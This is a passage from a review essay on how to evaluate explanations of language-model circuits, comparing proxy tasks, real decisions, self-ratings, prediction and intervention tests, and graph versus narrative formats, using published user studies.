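Different ratings of the same text were not always correlated either. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful did not tend to show larger gains in perceived understanding (*r* = −0.01).

### Giving readers a job to do

If an explanation helps engineers find faults faster, an organisation has good reason to pay for it, regardless of how the engineers would score on a transfer test. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend evaluating how well people and machines perform together, as well as how each performs alone. A practical task can also show whether people read an explanation when they don't have to. A comprehension test can't show this because it directs their attention to the explanation.

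Buçinca and colleagues tested whether simplified tasks and ratings predict performance on real decisions. They simulated an AI that judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of a meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

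In the first experiment, 183 people did forward simulation as a proxy task. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and an explanation, 19 had only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
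| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

Preference and trust reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although these made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Ratings of understanding did not identify the better explanation either, since people felt they understood the AI about equally well with both kinds. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

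Buçinca and colleagues conclude that proxy tasks can be misleading, and the reversal in preferences is strong evidence of this. The evidence from accuracy is narrower. Participants scored equally with the two explanations in the proxy task, and their overall scores in the real task did not differ significantly. But the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point difference on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which is where an explanation is most useful.

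They attribute the reversal to effort. People predicting an AI's decision have to study the explanation, so they prefer the kind that is easier to use. People making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation.

A follow-up study with 11 people is consistent with this idea. They did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder about the explanations. The group was small and mostly graduate students, so other differences could also account for the result. Still, the result suggests that testing people's comprehension during a practical task could change how they do the task.

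### Text, images and wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared visual, textual and combined explanations with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested one possible finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

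Participants saw 20 cases in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the AI's advice, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, so the researchers could separate good explanations from poor ones as well as right advice from wrong.

Participants liked the written explanations most, ranking them slightly ahead of the combined format, with heatmaps last. On average, they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

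Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but opposite effects in different cases cancelled out in this average. When the advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with the combined format and 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps. Text made people more likely to agree with the AI. This helped when the advice was right and the explanation was poor, and accuracy was then 5.7 points higher with text alone than with the combined format.

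The combined format did best when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In those cases it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 7.1 over text alone and 4.5 over heatmaps alone. A doctor can't know in advance which cases these are, and in the other cases people with the combined format did somewhat worse than those without an explanation.

For circuits, the results suggest that a well-written narrative may persuade people without helping them judge whether it is right. They are weaker evidence about format itself, because the combined format gave people more information than either part. A heatmap marks a region, while the written explanations described details such as the size and severity of a finding. The radiologists also judged whether the explanations were medically correct, not whether they were faithful to the AI's computation.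 A doctor could therefore do well by checking the explanation against the X-ray, without knowing how the AI had reached its conclusion.

### Finding errors in written reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared formats for the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. People use these formats to check an answer, which is similar to how they use circuit explanations. But the formats are not circuit explanations, because the written reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation.

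The researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six. They inserted one error into some of the solutions. Each of 50 participants judged a solution in every format, choosing the step that contained an error or saying there was none. The table covers three of the formats. In the planned format, the model writes a plan and carries it out, and in the decomposed format it splits the problem into smaller ones and solves them in order.

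| Format | Overall preference | False alarms on correct solutions | Inserted errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Planned | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Decomposed | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |

Nearly half the participants preferred one of the two more structured formats, but they were best at finding errors in the plain one. Sixteen said the decomposed format best supported critical evaluation and six chose the plain one, although the decomposed format led to the most false alarms.

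Participants' ratings of how easy each format was to understand predicted their performance better than their preferences did. They rated the plain format the easiest of the six, and it also had the best results on both error measures. How well a rating predicts performance may therefore depend a lot on what researchers ask.

The numbers behind these percentages are small. The plain and planned formats differed by only two votes in overall preference. Each format had at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and altered solutions, so a few extra mistakes could account for the difference in false alarms. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. But each format came from a different prompt, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that length, wording and level of detail may explain some of the differences.

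### How people can succeed without understanding

In both the meal and X-ray experiments, people could do better simply by trusting the AI more. Suppose that people decide whether to accept an AI's yes-or-no advice, and that rejecting wrong advice gives them the right answer:

accuracy = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice accepted) + (share that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

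If 75% of an AI's advice is right, and people accept 80% of the right advice and reject 40% of the wrong advice, their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%. If a persuasive narrative then makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same narrative would lower their accuracy from 56% to 54%.

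This problem was large in the meal experiment. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation without looking at the food.

The AI's accuracy can determine which explanation appears better. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the results in the table above give people an overall accuracy of about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would have been about 77% and 79%. This reversal is only an illustration, because the difference between the two explanations when the AI's recommendation was correct was not statistically significant.

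Readers with prior skill can also succeed without understanding the explanation. An experienced engineer may recognise a fault from the model's outputs and fix it without reading the circuit explanation. In Labarta and colleagues' study of CLIP, participants sometimes corrected errors by trial and error without identifying the cause. Differences in skill also add noise, so a practical test may need many participants. Kayser and colleagues reduced this problem by having every participant work in all four conditions and by adjusting their analysis for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the X-rays.

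People who understand an explanation perfectly may still fail at the task. For example, someone may know exactly how the Dallas circuit works but have to fix an error that arises elsewhere in the model. They may also run out of time. Doctors and students took an average of 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with the combined format. The extra seven seconds are easy to accept for a single case but could matter in a busy hospital or to an engineer with hundreds of outputs to check.

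### Using both measures to compare formats

A practical task for circuit formats could resemble the X-ray study. An automated assistant would propose a cause for each of a model's errors, such as "the features that push it to name a capital were too weak", and would sometimes be wrong. Engineers would see the relevant circuit as a graph, a narrative or both, and decide whether to accept the diagnosis. A control group would see only the diagnosis.

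Researchers would need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong diagnoses. If readers of the narrative accept more of both, the narrative has made them more trusting. If they accept more right diagnoses and fewer wrong ones, it has helped them judge the diagnoses. Readers should do this task before any comprehension test, because questions about the circuit might make them study the explanation more closely than they would at work.

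Ratings can add information that neither kind of test provides, as long as researchers ask each question separately. Readers could rate how well they understand the mechanism and how easy the explanation was to follow, then say which format they would choose for the next circuit. They should answer before they see any scores, and rate their understanding again after writing down how the circuit works.

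Comparing the ratings with test scores would show whether a format makes people overconfident. Suppose narrative readers rate their understanding at 5.8 out of 7 and answer six of twelve transfer questions correctly, while graph readers rate theirs at 4.9 and answer eight. The graph is the better choice for understanding, but engineers may need persuading to use it. Those who read only the narrative may not realise what they have missed. If both groups answered eight correctly, the higher rating would be a good reason to choose the narrative.

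## Whether predicting correctly shows a grasp of the mechanism

Readers can score well on both ratings and practical tasks without understanding a circuit. Predicting outputs seems like a stricter test, because feeling sure of a prediction doesn't make it correct. But people who favour intervention questions object that someone can predict a model's outputs perfectly with no idea how it produces them.

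The objection relies on a distinction like Mayer's between knowing a rule and having a mental model. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call the two "functional" and "structural" understanding. Knowing that a switch lights a bulb is functional, while knowing how the current lights the bulb is structural and carries over to other circuits.

### Two routes to the same answer

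Suppose one model has memorised the state capital for each city, so that "Dallas" leads straight to "Austin", while another works out the state first and then its capital. Anthropic calls the first kind a "regurgitating" model. Both models answer "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland, so a reader who believes the wrong account makes the same predictions as a reader who believes the right one. Asking about other well-known cities doesn't help, because the two readers will agree about those too.

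The table shows what three people would predict.

| Question | Thinks the model memorised the pairs | Thinks it goes through the state | Knows only geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output for Oakland? | "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" |
| Researchers replace "Texas" with "California" inside the model. What is the output for Dallas? | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | Has to guess |
| What is the output for a small Texas town that the training data never mentions alongside Austin? | Probably a wrong answer | "Austin" | "Austin" |
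| Researchers edit the model so that it gives Houston as the capital of Texas. What is the output for Dallas? | "Austin" | "Houston" | Has to guess |

Replacing "Texas" with "California" separates the two accounts because a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" does not pass through "Texas". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes this direct link in Claude 3.5 Haiku too, alongside the route through "Texas", so a reader has to know that the route through "Texas" is stronger to predict "Sacramento".

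In the last two rows of the table, the two models give different outputs, and research on language models suggests that such cases are common. A defender of output tests could argue that the difference between two models doesn't matter to users if their outputs are always the same, but that argument doesn't apply to these cases.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) discuss a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out that the year was 1984 and recall that the United States hosted the Games. It could also answer "United States" because that name often appears near Johansson's. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to such shortcuts. To rule them out, they searched about 4.8 billion documents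 and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document.

They then tested 41 models, counting only questions for which a model knew both of the separate facts. The best models got over 80% right when the intermediate step was a country, but about 6% when it was a year. The models were from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a reader who assumed that a model combines any two facts it knows would have made many wrong predictions about years. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also reports widespread "shortcut-like memorization" in modern language models.

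The edit in the last row matters to engineers. Yang and colleagues point out that correcting a component fact will not change a combined fact that the model has stored separately. An engineer who thinks the model first identifies a city's state would correct that state's capital once and expect the answer for every city in the state to change. If the model had memorised city-capital pairs, the old answers would remain.

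The argument from rival mechanisms therefore works against output tests made of familiar examples, but not against every output test. Researchers could write output questions for which the two accounts lead to different answers, such as the one about the small town. This takes a lot of work because they need to know what the training data contained. A person who knows only geography would also get the small-town question right whenever the model goes through the state, a flaw the swap doesn't have.

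Even intervention questions might be answered correctly by a reader who has the wrong mechanism in mind. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour, and that several different algorithms can match the same network in causal tests. The California swap rules out pure memorisation, but other accounts might also predict "Sacramento". A correct answer is evidence that the reader can tell the true mechanism from particular alternatives, so researchers need to choose those alternatives before they write the questions.

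### Predicting from what people already know

Someone who knows US geography can answer the Oakland question without any explanation, and the same problem arises with other subjects. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) studied a model that decides whether an Amazon review is really about a given product, in this case chocolate bars. The model turns each review into 768 numbers, compresses them and tries to rebuild the original numbers. If it rebuilds them badly, it classes the review as an anomaly.

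The researchers recruited 241 students and staff at their university and followed Hase and Bansal's forward test. Participants studied 20 reviews and made predictions for ten, before and after seeing the explanations. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation: words that are frequent in reviews of chocolate bars, the five words that most influenced the output according to a method called SHAP, or a paragraph written by the language model GPT-3.

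| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 |
| SHAP | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 |

Half the reviews were anomalies, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Participants scored well above that before they saw any explanations, none of which described how the model compresses and rebuilds a review. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suggest that people could solve the task themselves. Anyone can tell whether a review is about chocolate, and the model was usually right, so participants' judgements usually matched the model's. Balancing the reviews by whether the model was correct, as Hase and Bansal did, would have removed most of this advantage.

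The participants had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling effect does not explain why the explanations did not help. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues think some people kept applying their own criteria, despite repeated reminders to predict the model's output. If so, prior knowledge raised the baseline and also gave people a reason to ignore the explanations.

Participants later ranked the three kinds of explanation by how useful they were for understanding the model's reasoning. GPT-3's paragraphs ranked higher than SHAP's words, with average ranks of 1.7 and 2.1. Yet GPT-3 had no access to the model and was given only the task, the review and the output, whereas SHAP measured how much each word affected the output.

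Subtracting a no-explanation baseline corrects a group's average score for prior knowledge, but not an individual's score. If the baseline is 73% and one reader scores 80%, we can't tell whether that reader learned from the explanation or was already good at the task.

### A task that prior knowledge cannot solve

In their experiment with random-looking curves, Baer and colleagues invented both the data and the AI, so participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. The 200 participants saw heatmaps, more accurate for some than for others, that showed where to look but not what to look for. They had to discover that a peak there meant class A and a valley meant class B.

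After the 20 test predictions, participants described in their own words what pattern they thought the AI used. Two researchers sorted the answers. They counted an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or troughs, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend. They put answers that reported no pattern or described only the heatmap in a third category.

| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
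|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

In the groups with 85% or 100% overlap, more people predicted accurately and more people also knew the rule. In the two groups with the least overlap, nobody predicted more than 75% of the outputs correctly.

The link was weaker among individuals. In the group with perfect explanations, 23 people scored at least 80% (16 out of 20). Twelve of them stated the right rule, nine stated a wrong one and two stated none. Luck can't explain the other 11 high scores, because someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of scoring that high. These 11 people had learned something that let them predict the AI, but they did not describe the rule it followed.

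Among people who stated the right rule, two of the 14 shown perfect explanations scored below 80%, as did nine of the 17 shown explanations with 85% overlap. In the 85% group, the heatmap was slightly out of place, so people who knew the rule could still apply it to the wrong part of the curve. A low score on an output test therefore doesn't prove that a reader has missed the rule.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) found something similar in a larger study, which compared 1,250 participants' mental models of an algorithm with what the algorithm did. People whose mental model matched completely predicted 97.5% of its behaviour correctly. But about 8% of participants, or roughly 100 people, scored at least 80% with a mental model that matched poorly or not at all. Only 133 people had a mental model that matched well, so at least four in ten of those who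 scored at least 80% had a poor one.

### Self-ratings do not identify who knows the rule

Asking people whether they understand a model may not reliably identify those who predict well without knowing the rule. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements, including one on whether they understood how the AI works. Among participants given perfect explanations, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero. Even with 55% overlap, where the average score was close to chance, 37% of participants agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% of those given perfect explanations.

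The lack of correlation in the bottom two groups is weaker evidence against self-ratings than it seems. If everyone guessed on all 20 questions, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figures were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the variation in those groups came from luck, which no rating could have predicted. The group with 85% overlap is more informative because it included people with high scores, and its correlations were still mostly near zero. With 51 people, though, a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected.

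### Knowing a rule without being able to state it

Perhaps the 11 high scorers who did not give the right rule knew it but could not put it into words. Psychologists have studied such knowledge for decades under the name of implicit learning. In one well-known type of experiment, people memorise strings of letters that follow the rules of an artificial grammar. They become increasingly sensitive to the grammar but cannot state its rules, as *The Role of In-Group and Out-Group Facial Feedback in Implicit Rule Learning* describes. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of this research, notes that asking people to choose between options seems to reveal such knowledge better than asking for free reports. Free reports may also miss knowledge held with little confidence, according to *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, a study of how people learn sound patterns.

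This account is plausible for the curve experiment, where participants had to discover an abstract pattern themselves and describe it in a sentence or two, but it is less plausible for circuits. A circuit explanation already gives readers the words they need, since even a graph has boxes labeled "Texas" and "say a capital". A reader who has studied one and still can't name "Texas" as an intermediate step has probably missed or forgotten it.

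Errors in sorting the answers are another possible explanation. The two researchers initially agreed on 173 of the 200 answers, a kappa of 0.745, and settled the rest by discussion. If they disagreed as often on the 23 high scorers as on everyone else, they would have disputed about three of those answers. That could change the split of 12, nine and two slightly, but it can't account for all 11 people. A strict definition of the right rule is a more serious problem, because two people who both apply it will agree, so their agreement doesn't rule this problem out. Someone who wrote that the AI checks whether the line rises within the dark area might have noticed the peaks and still count as wrong. Conversely, Baer and colleagues point out that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as right without showing full understanding.

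A follow-up question could distinguish between these explanations. After describing the rule in their own words, participants would choose it from a list of four. If the high scorers who had described the rule wrongly now chose the right one, they would have known it but struggled to put it into words. If they chose a wrong one, they would have been predicting correctly without knowing the rule.

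The simulated AI in the experiment had no internal parts, a limit that matters more for circuits. "A peak means A" is a rule about inputs and outputs, like "the model names the capital of the state", so someone who states it correctly has still not described a mechanism. The experiment shows that people can predict accurately without being able to state even the rule. It can't show how many of those who know the rule would also know the steps behind it.

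### Prediction as one ability among several

Baer and colleagues take their view of prediction as one ability among several from Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, who propose that researchers treat understanding an AI system as a set of abilities. They group these abilities into six clusters, listed here roughly from least to most demanding:

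- **Recognising** what a piece of information about the system means
- **Assessing** whether an output or another aspect of the system is adequate
- **Predicting** what the system will do
- **Intervening** on the system to achieve a goal
- **Explaining** how the system works or why it did something
- **Designing** a system of that kind

Intervening and explaining are at the same level. The order of the levels is only a tendency, since people can have a more demanding ability while lacking some of the easier ones.

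Speith and colleagues agree with the argument from rival mechanisms that people can learn to predict a system just by observing its inputs and outputs, with no knowledge of its components. Intervening typically requires knowing what to change. They describe intervening as starting from a desired result and working backwards, as in "What would you change inside the model to make it answer 'Atlanta'?" Most of the intervention questions in the earlier sections go from a change to its effect. A test could include both kinds of question.

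They also answer the objection that abilities result from understanding rather than constitute it, so a person might understand a system but lack the language skills to explain it. They accept that abilities may not fully capture the concept, but argue that researchers need something they can measure. Another objection is that people can seem to have an ability they lack, by repeating an explanation they don't understand or by making a lucky guess. They reply that parroting and lucky guesses don't really count as explaining and predicting. Testers can detect both by asking people to rephrase the explanation and to predict what happens in a range of altered cases.

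These checks screen out readers who are parroting or guessing luckily, but not readers who know geography, whose predictions about Dallas, Oakland and many other cities are reliable. Speith and colleagues seem willing to accept this consequence, because one of their examples is a job consultant who can predict from experience how a hiring system will rank an applicant. The consultant understands the system in some sense, but may not understand its mechanism at all.

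The account is more useful for making claims specific than for defining understanding. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses it as a definition, saying that a person understands something if and only if they have one or several of the abilities. By that standard, anyone who can name state capitals would count as understanding the Dallas circuit. Researchers who measure only forward simulation can instead report that an explanation helped people predict the model, and reserve "understand the mechanism" for studies that also test intervening or explaining.

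### Which inferences hold, and what would settle the rest

If readers predict outputs better than comparable people without the explanation, they have learned something about how the model behaves. For many purposes that is enough. A user who wants to know when a model will be wrong, for example, may not care how it reaches its answers. But better prediction doesn't show that readers know the mechanism, because a simple rule would have produced the same score. Readers who predict poorly may still know the mechanism but apply that knowledge badly.

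Defenders of output tests can accept that prediction and knowledge of the mechanism differ, and make the more modest claim that explanations which improve one usually improve the other. The existing evidence does not rule this out. If the claim is true, output tests will usually still identify the better explanation, and they take much less work than intervention tests, whose answer keys need experiments on the model's internals.

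An experiment with an invented country could test this. Researchers would make up the towns, provinces and capitals so that nobody could know the answers in advance, then train two small models that give the same answer as each other when asked for a town's capital. One would identify the town's province and use it to find the capital. The other would memorise which capital goes with each town, and would learn to name provinces as a separate task so that it had province features that didn't affect its choice of capital. The researchers would have to confirm by intervention that the models worked this way.

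All participants would learn the invented geography. Some would also read an explanation of one of the models, in one of several versions that make the same claims with varying clarity. The rest would get only the rule that the model names the capital of the town's province. Everyone would then predict outputs for a set of towns and answer questions such as "Researchers replace the features for this town's province with those for another province. Which capital does the model name?" The answer is the other province's capital for one model and the original capital for the other, so participants can't work it out from the wording of the question.

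People who had only the rule should do well on the outputs and no better than chance on the swaps. That would confirm the argument from rival mechanisms, but it is the expected result. The scores of people who had read an explanation would be more informative. If the versions that led to the best output scores also led to the best swap scores, researchers could choose between explanations using the output test, which is easier to run. If several versions led to equal output scores but very different swap scores, the output test would miss differences that matter to someone who wants to know how the model works.

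## Whether a test favours the format it resembles

Even a question that separates the right mechanism from a wrong one may be easier for readers of one format than for readers of another. Suppose two people understand the Dallas circuit equally well, one from the graph and one from the narrative. If the graph reader scores higher because the questions resemble the graph, the test is biased. But graph readers may also score higher because the graph taught them more, which is what the test is meant to measure, and the scores can look the same in both cases.

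Each question below gives some readers an advantage that has little to do with how well they understand the circuit.

| Question | Who has an advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List every route from "Dallas" to the output "Austin". | Anyone with the graph in view | They can read the routes off the graph |
| Draw the circuit, with an arrow for each causal link. | Graph and combined readers | They have seen a drawing they can reproduce |
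| Does the shortcut from "Dallas" pass through "say Austin"? | Graph and combined readers | The narrative leaves this out |
| Which word besides "Dallas" activates the "Texas" features? | Combined readers | They have met the answer twice, and have probably studied for longer |

A test can also favour the narrative format. If researchers ask for a written explanation, narrative readers can reproduce sentences they have just read, while graph readers have to compose their own.

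### Reading answers off a diagram

Corter, Mason and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying causal pathways with and without diagrams*, asked a question very similar to the one about routes. They gave 172 people nine causal links between five variables, such as "H affects C", and asked for all the ways H could influence R. The links appeared as a line of text, a column of text or a diagram with arrows, all with the same information. With the diagram, 50% of people answered completely correctly, compared with 43% for the line and 24% for the column.

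A second experiment, with 212 people and ten links between six variables, gave a similar result. Participants answered 52% and 62% of questions correctly with two versions of the diagram, and 39% and 42% with the two text layouts. The overall advantage of diagrams over text was statistically significant in both experiments.

Most mistakes were omissions, usually of long routes. In the first experiment, 54% of people found the longest route. Diagrams raised that figure by 17 percentage points, but the gain on shorter routes was 5 points or less. The Dallas graph has three routes from "Dallas" to the output and none is long, so the graph's advantage on such a question might be modest. The advantage would probably be larger for a circuit with fifty boxes.

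Layout can matter as much as format. In the first experiment, scores for the line and the column of text differed by 19 points, though both contained the same words, while scores for the line and the diagram differed by only 7. The two text layouts scored about the same in the second experiment, so the 19-point gap may have been partly due to chance.

Mason (2013), in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, a dissertation at Columbia University, studied whether what the variables stand for affects how well people reason about a causal system. In the first experiment, 160 people answered four questions about a six-variable system that stayed on the screen. They had to list the routes between two variables, the causes of one and the effects of another, and then explain why two variables were correlated. Some people saw letters, and others saw real-world variables such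 as combat duration, smoking and premature death. The table gives the average number of completely correct answers out of four.

| | Letters | Real-world names |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Diagram | 2.64 | 1.54 |

The diagram helped only when the variables were letters. Diagrams with real-world names scored low partly because some people misread the question about effects as a repeat of the question about causes, but Mason found the same overall pattern after removing that question.

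The advantage that diagrams have with letters may not carry over to circuit graphs, whose boxes have meaningful names such as "Texas". People also traced arrows best when there was nothing else to understand, which supports the earlier worry that readers can answer tracing questions without knowing what the labels mean. Diagrams made no significant difference on the question that asked for an explanation, but scores on it were low for everyone, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

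Small choices in how a diagram is drawn can matter more than the choice between a diagram and text, so we learn little about graphs in general when a badly drawn one loses to a good narrative. In Mason's second experiment, with 177 people, some diagrams had the word "affects" in the middle of each line instead of an arrowhead. The average score was 2.61 out of four with arrowheads and 0.33 with the word, mainly because people thought the links ran in both directions. In a third experiment, with 104 people and three questions, Mason moved the word to the end of the line and admitted only people who had passed a check on how to read the links. The average was then 2.09 with arrowheads and 1.60 with the word, while the two text versions averaged 1.58 and 1.36.

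Text readers may also turn their text into a diagram. In the two experiments by Corter and colleagues, 27% and 31% of text readers reported drawing one, as did 24 of the 52 in Mason's third experiment. If a circuit test allows scratch paper, some narrative readers will be working from a graph by the end. Researchers could forbid drawing, but engineers can draw at work, so it is better to allow it and record who drew what.

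If researchers take the explanation away to prevent copying, the way people give their answers can still favour one format.

### Drawing, writing and pictures in the questions

Menendez, Sabbagh and colleagues (2023), in *Timelines or time cycles*, showed 161 undergraduates a 90-second lesson on the life cycle of the ladybird, with the stages arranged in either a line or a circle. Before the lesson, about half of each group drew the life cycle as a circle. The two groups learned equally well, but afterwards each tended to draw the layout it had seen. In a second study with 195 students, the lesson also affected how they drew the life cycle of a butterfly, which it had not shown.

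A drawing therefore partly records the picture that someone studied. If scorers compare readers' drawings with the original graph, they will reward graph readers for putting "Dallas" at the bottom and "Austin" at the top. Scorers could avoid this by ignoring position and giving a point for each correct link. The task would still be somewhat harder for narrative readers, who would have to invent a diagram while graph readers remembered one.

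The lesson also changed which format people preferred. In the first study, people who had seen the circle chose a circular diagram over a linear one 77% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had seen the line. So if researchers show people one format and then ask which they prefer, some answers may reflect what people have just seen.

Soemer and Schwan's *Task-Appropriate Visualizations* (2016) provides the clearest evidence that a test can favour the material it resembles. People studied invented characters in the style of Chinese writing from animations, single still pictures or sequences of stills, and then had to recognise them. Those who had studied single pictures did best at learning the characters' shapes and stroke order. When a further experiment changed the test to use sequences of pictures, people who had studied sequences did best, whatever the researchers had asked them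 to learn. The effect would probably be smaller in a test of whether readers understand a circuit, because recognising a shape depends much more on appearance than following a causal chain does.

Most comparisons of formats use only one kind of test, so nobody can check whether the test favoured the format it resembled. In *Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video*, MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod had 385 students go through a lecture twice, either as text both times, as video both times, or once in each format. The students then answered ten written multiple-choice questions. Those who read the text first averaged 52%, and those who watched the video first averaged 46%. The researchers suggest that reading demands more attention and more active processing, but the written questions may also have reminded readers of sentences they had seen. A spoken version of the test would have helped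 to decide between these explanations.

Their experiment does include an easy way to get a baseline. Each student also took the test for a second lecture they had not studied, and the average score was 30%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. In a circuit study, each reader could similarly study one of two circuits and answer questions about both.

Research on school tests suggests that printing the graph beside a question about one of its arrows could change the scores a lot. In *Multimedia effects in testing*, Schewior and Lindner (2026) combined 158 effects from 42 studies of pictures in test questions. Decorative pictures made no difference, but representational ones, which depict what the question is about, raised scores by *g* = 0.35. Lei and colleagues found a smaller effect, 0.232, for adding illustrations to the science texts students learn from, so a picture in the test may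 affect scores as much as one in the lesson.

In *A multimedia effect for multiple-choice and constructed-response test items*, Lindner, Schult and Mayer (2022) gave 575 fifth- and sixth-graders 28 science questions. Pictures raised scores on multiple-choice questions, and raised them slightly more on questions that pupils answered in their own words. The content of the picture matters more than the question format. *How representational pictures enhance students' performance and test-taking pleasure in low-stakes assessment*, a study of 305 schoolchildren, found that pictures made questions easier only if they showed information needed for the answer, although pupils enjoyed the other pictures too.

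None of this research shows that pictures in questions favour people who learned from pictures, because the researchers varied the questions and not the lessons. If a graph beside the question helps everyone equally, the comparison between formats stays fair. That seems unlikely for circuits, since graph readers would already have studied the graph, while narrative readers would be seeing it for the first time. A question in words is safer as long as it uses only terms that appear in every format, such as "the 'Texas' features" rather than "the box above 'Dallas'".

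### When the formats differ in content

Graphs and narratives rarely carry the same information. *Learning With Diagrams and Visualizations* (Menendez, 2026), a review of research in science and mathematics education, explains that researchers find them hard to equate because a picture can show at a glance many sizes and spatial relations that would take a long time to describe in words. The review also points out that people generally learn more when they get more relevant information in any form, so some of the benefit of adding pictures may come from the extra material. Few studies have tried to isolate what pictures themselves contribute.

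Researchers can match the content of two formats more easily for circuits than for most subjects, because a graph of boxes and arrows amounts to a list of claims. They can write out the list and check each version against it. The Dallas graph and narrative given earlier make the same main claims but differ in a detail. The graph shows the shortcut from "Dallas" arriving at "say Austin", whereas narrative readers learn only that it bypasses the "Texas" features, so they cannot answer the third question in the opening table, however well they understood the narrative. Adding half a sentence to the narrative would fix this.

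Making the content equal can also make the text unnatural. Corter and colleagues equalised the content by reducing the text to statements such as "H affects C, H affects R". This was a sound way to isolate the effect of the diagram, but nobody would explain a circuit like that, so the study compares diagrams with lists rather than with good prose.

Experiments with ordinary prose are harder to interpret. *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning* (McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues, 2007) used a text of about 1,400 words on what space travel does to the body. A diagram traced five chains of effects from the lack of gravity. In one, bones lose calcium, the kidneys have to filter more of it from the blood, and the risk of kidney stones rises.

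In the first experiment, people who studied the diagram with the text remembered the main ideas no better than people who had only the text. But they understood the five causal chains better, even when the researchers controlled for study time. In the second experiment, people who studied only the diagram did as well on both the main ideas and the chains as people who studied only the text.

A test with questions only about main ideas would have missed the benefit of the diagram. But that benefit may not have come from the diagram's format. Mason lists this experiment among those in which text readers received less information. The researchers attribute the benefit to the diagram making explicit the causal links that the text leaves implicit, and a better text could have stated those links too.

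A follow-up supports this interpretation. In two 2009 experiments, described by Verbrugge, Stas and Jaspaert (2017) in *Text, images and diagrams as information providers*, McCrudden's group had people read a text and then study a causal diagram, study a list or reread the text. Those who reread did worse than both other groups on questions about the steps in a chain and about how causes were linked to distant effects. Since the list had no arrows and still did better than rereading, much of the gain probably came from picking out the important steps.

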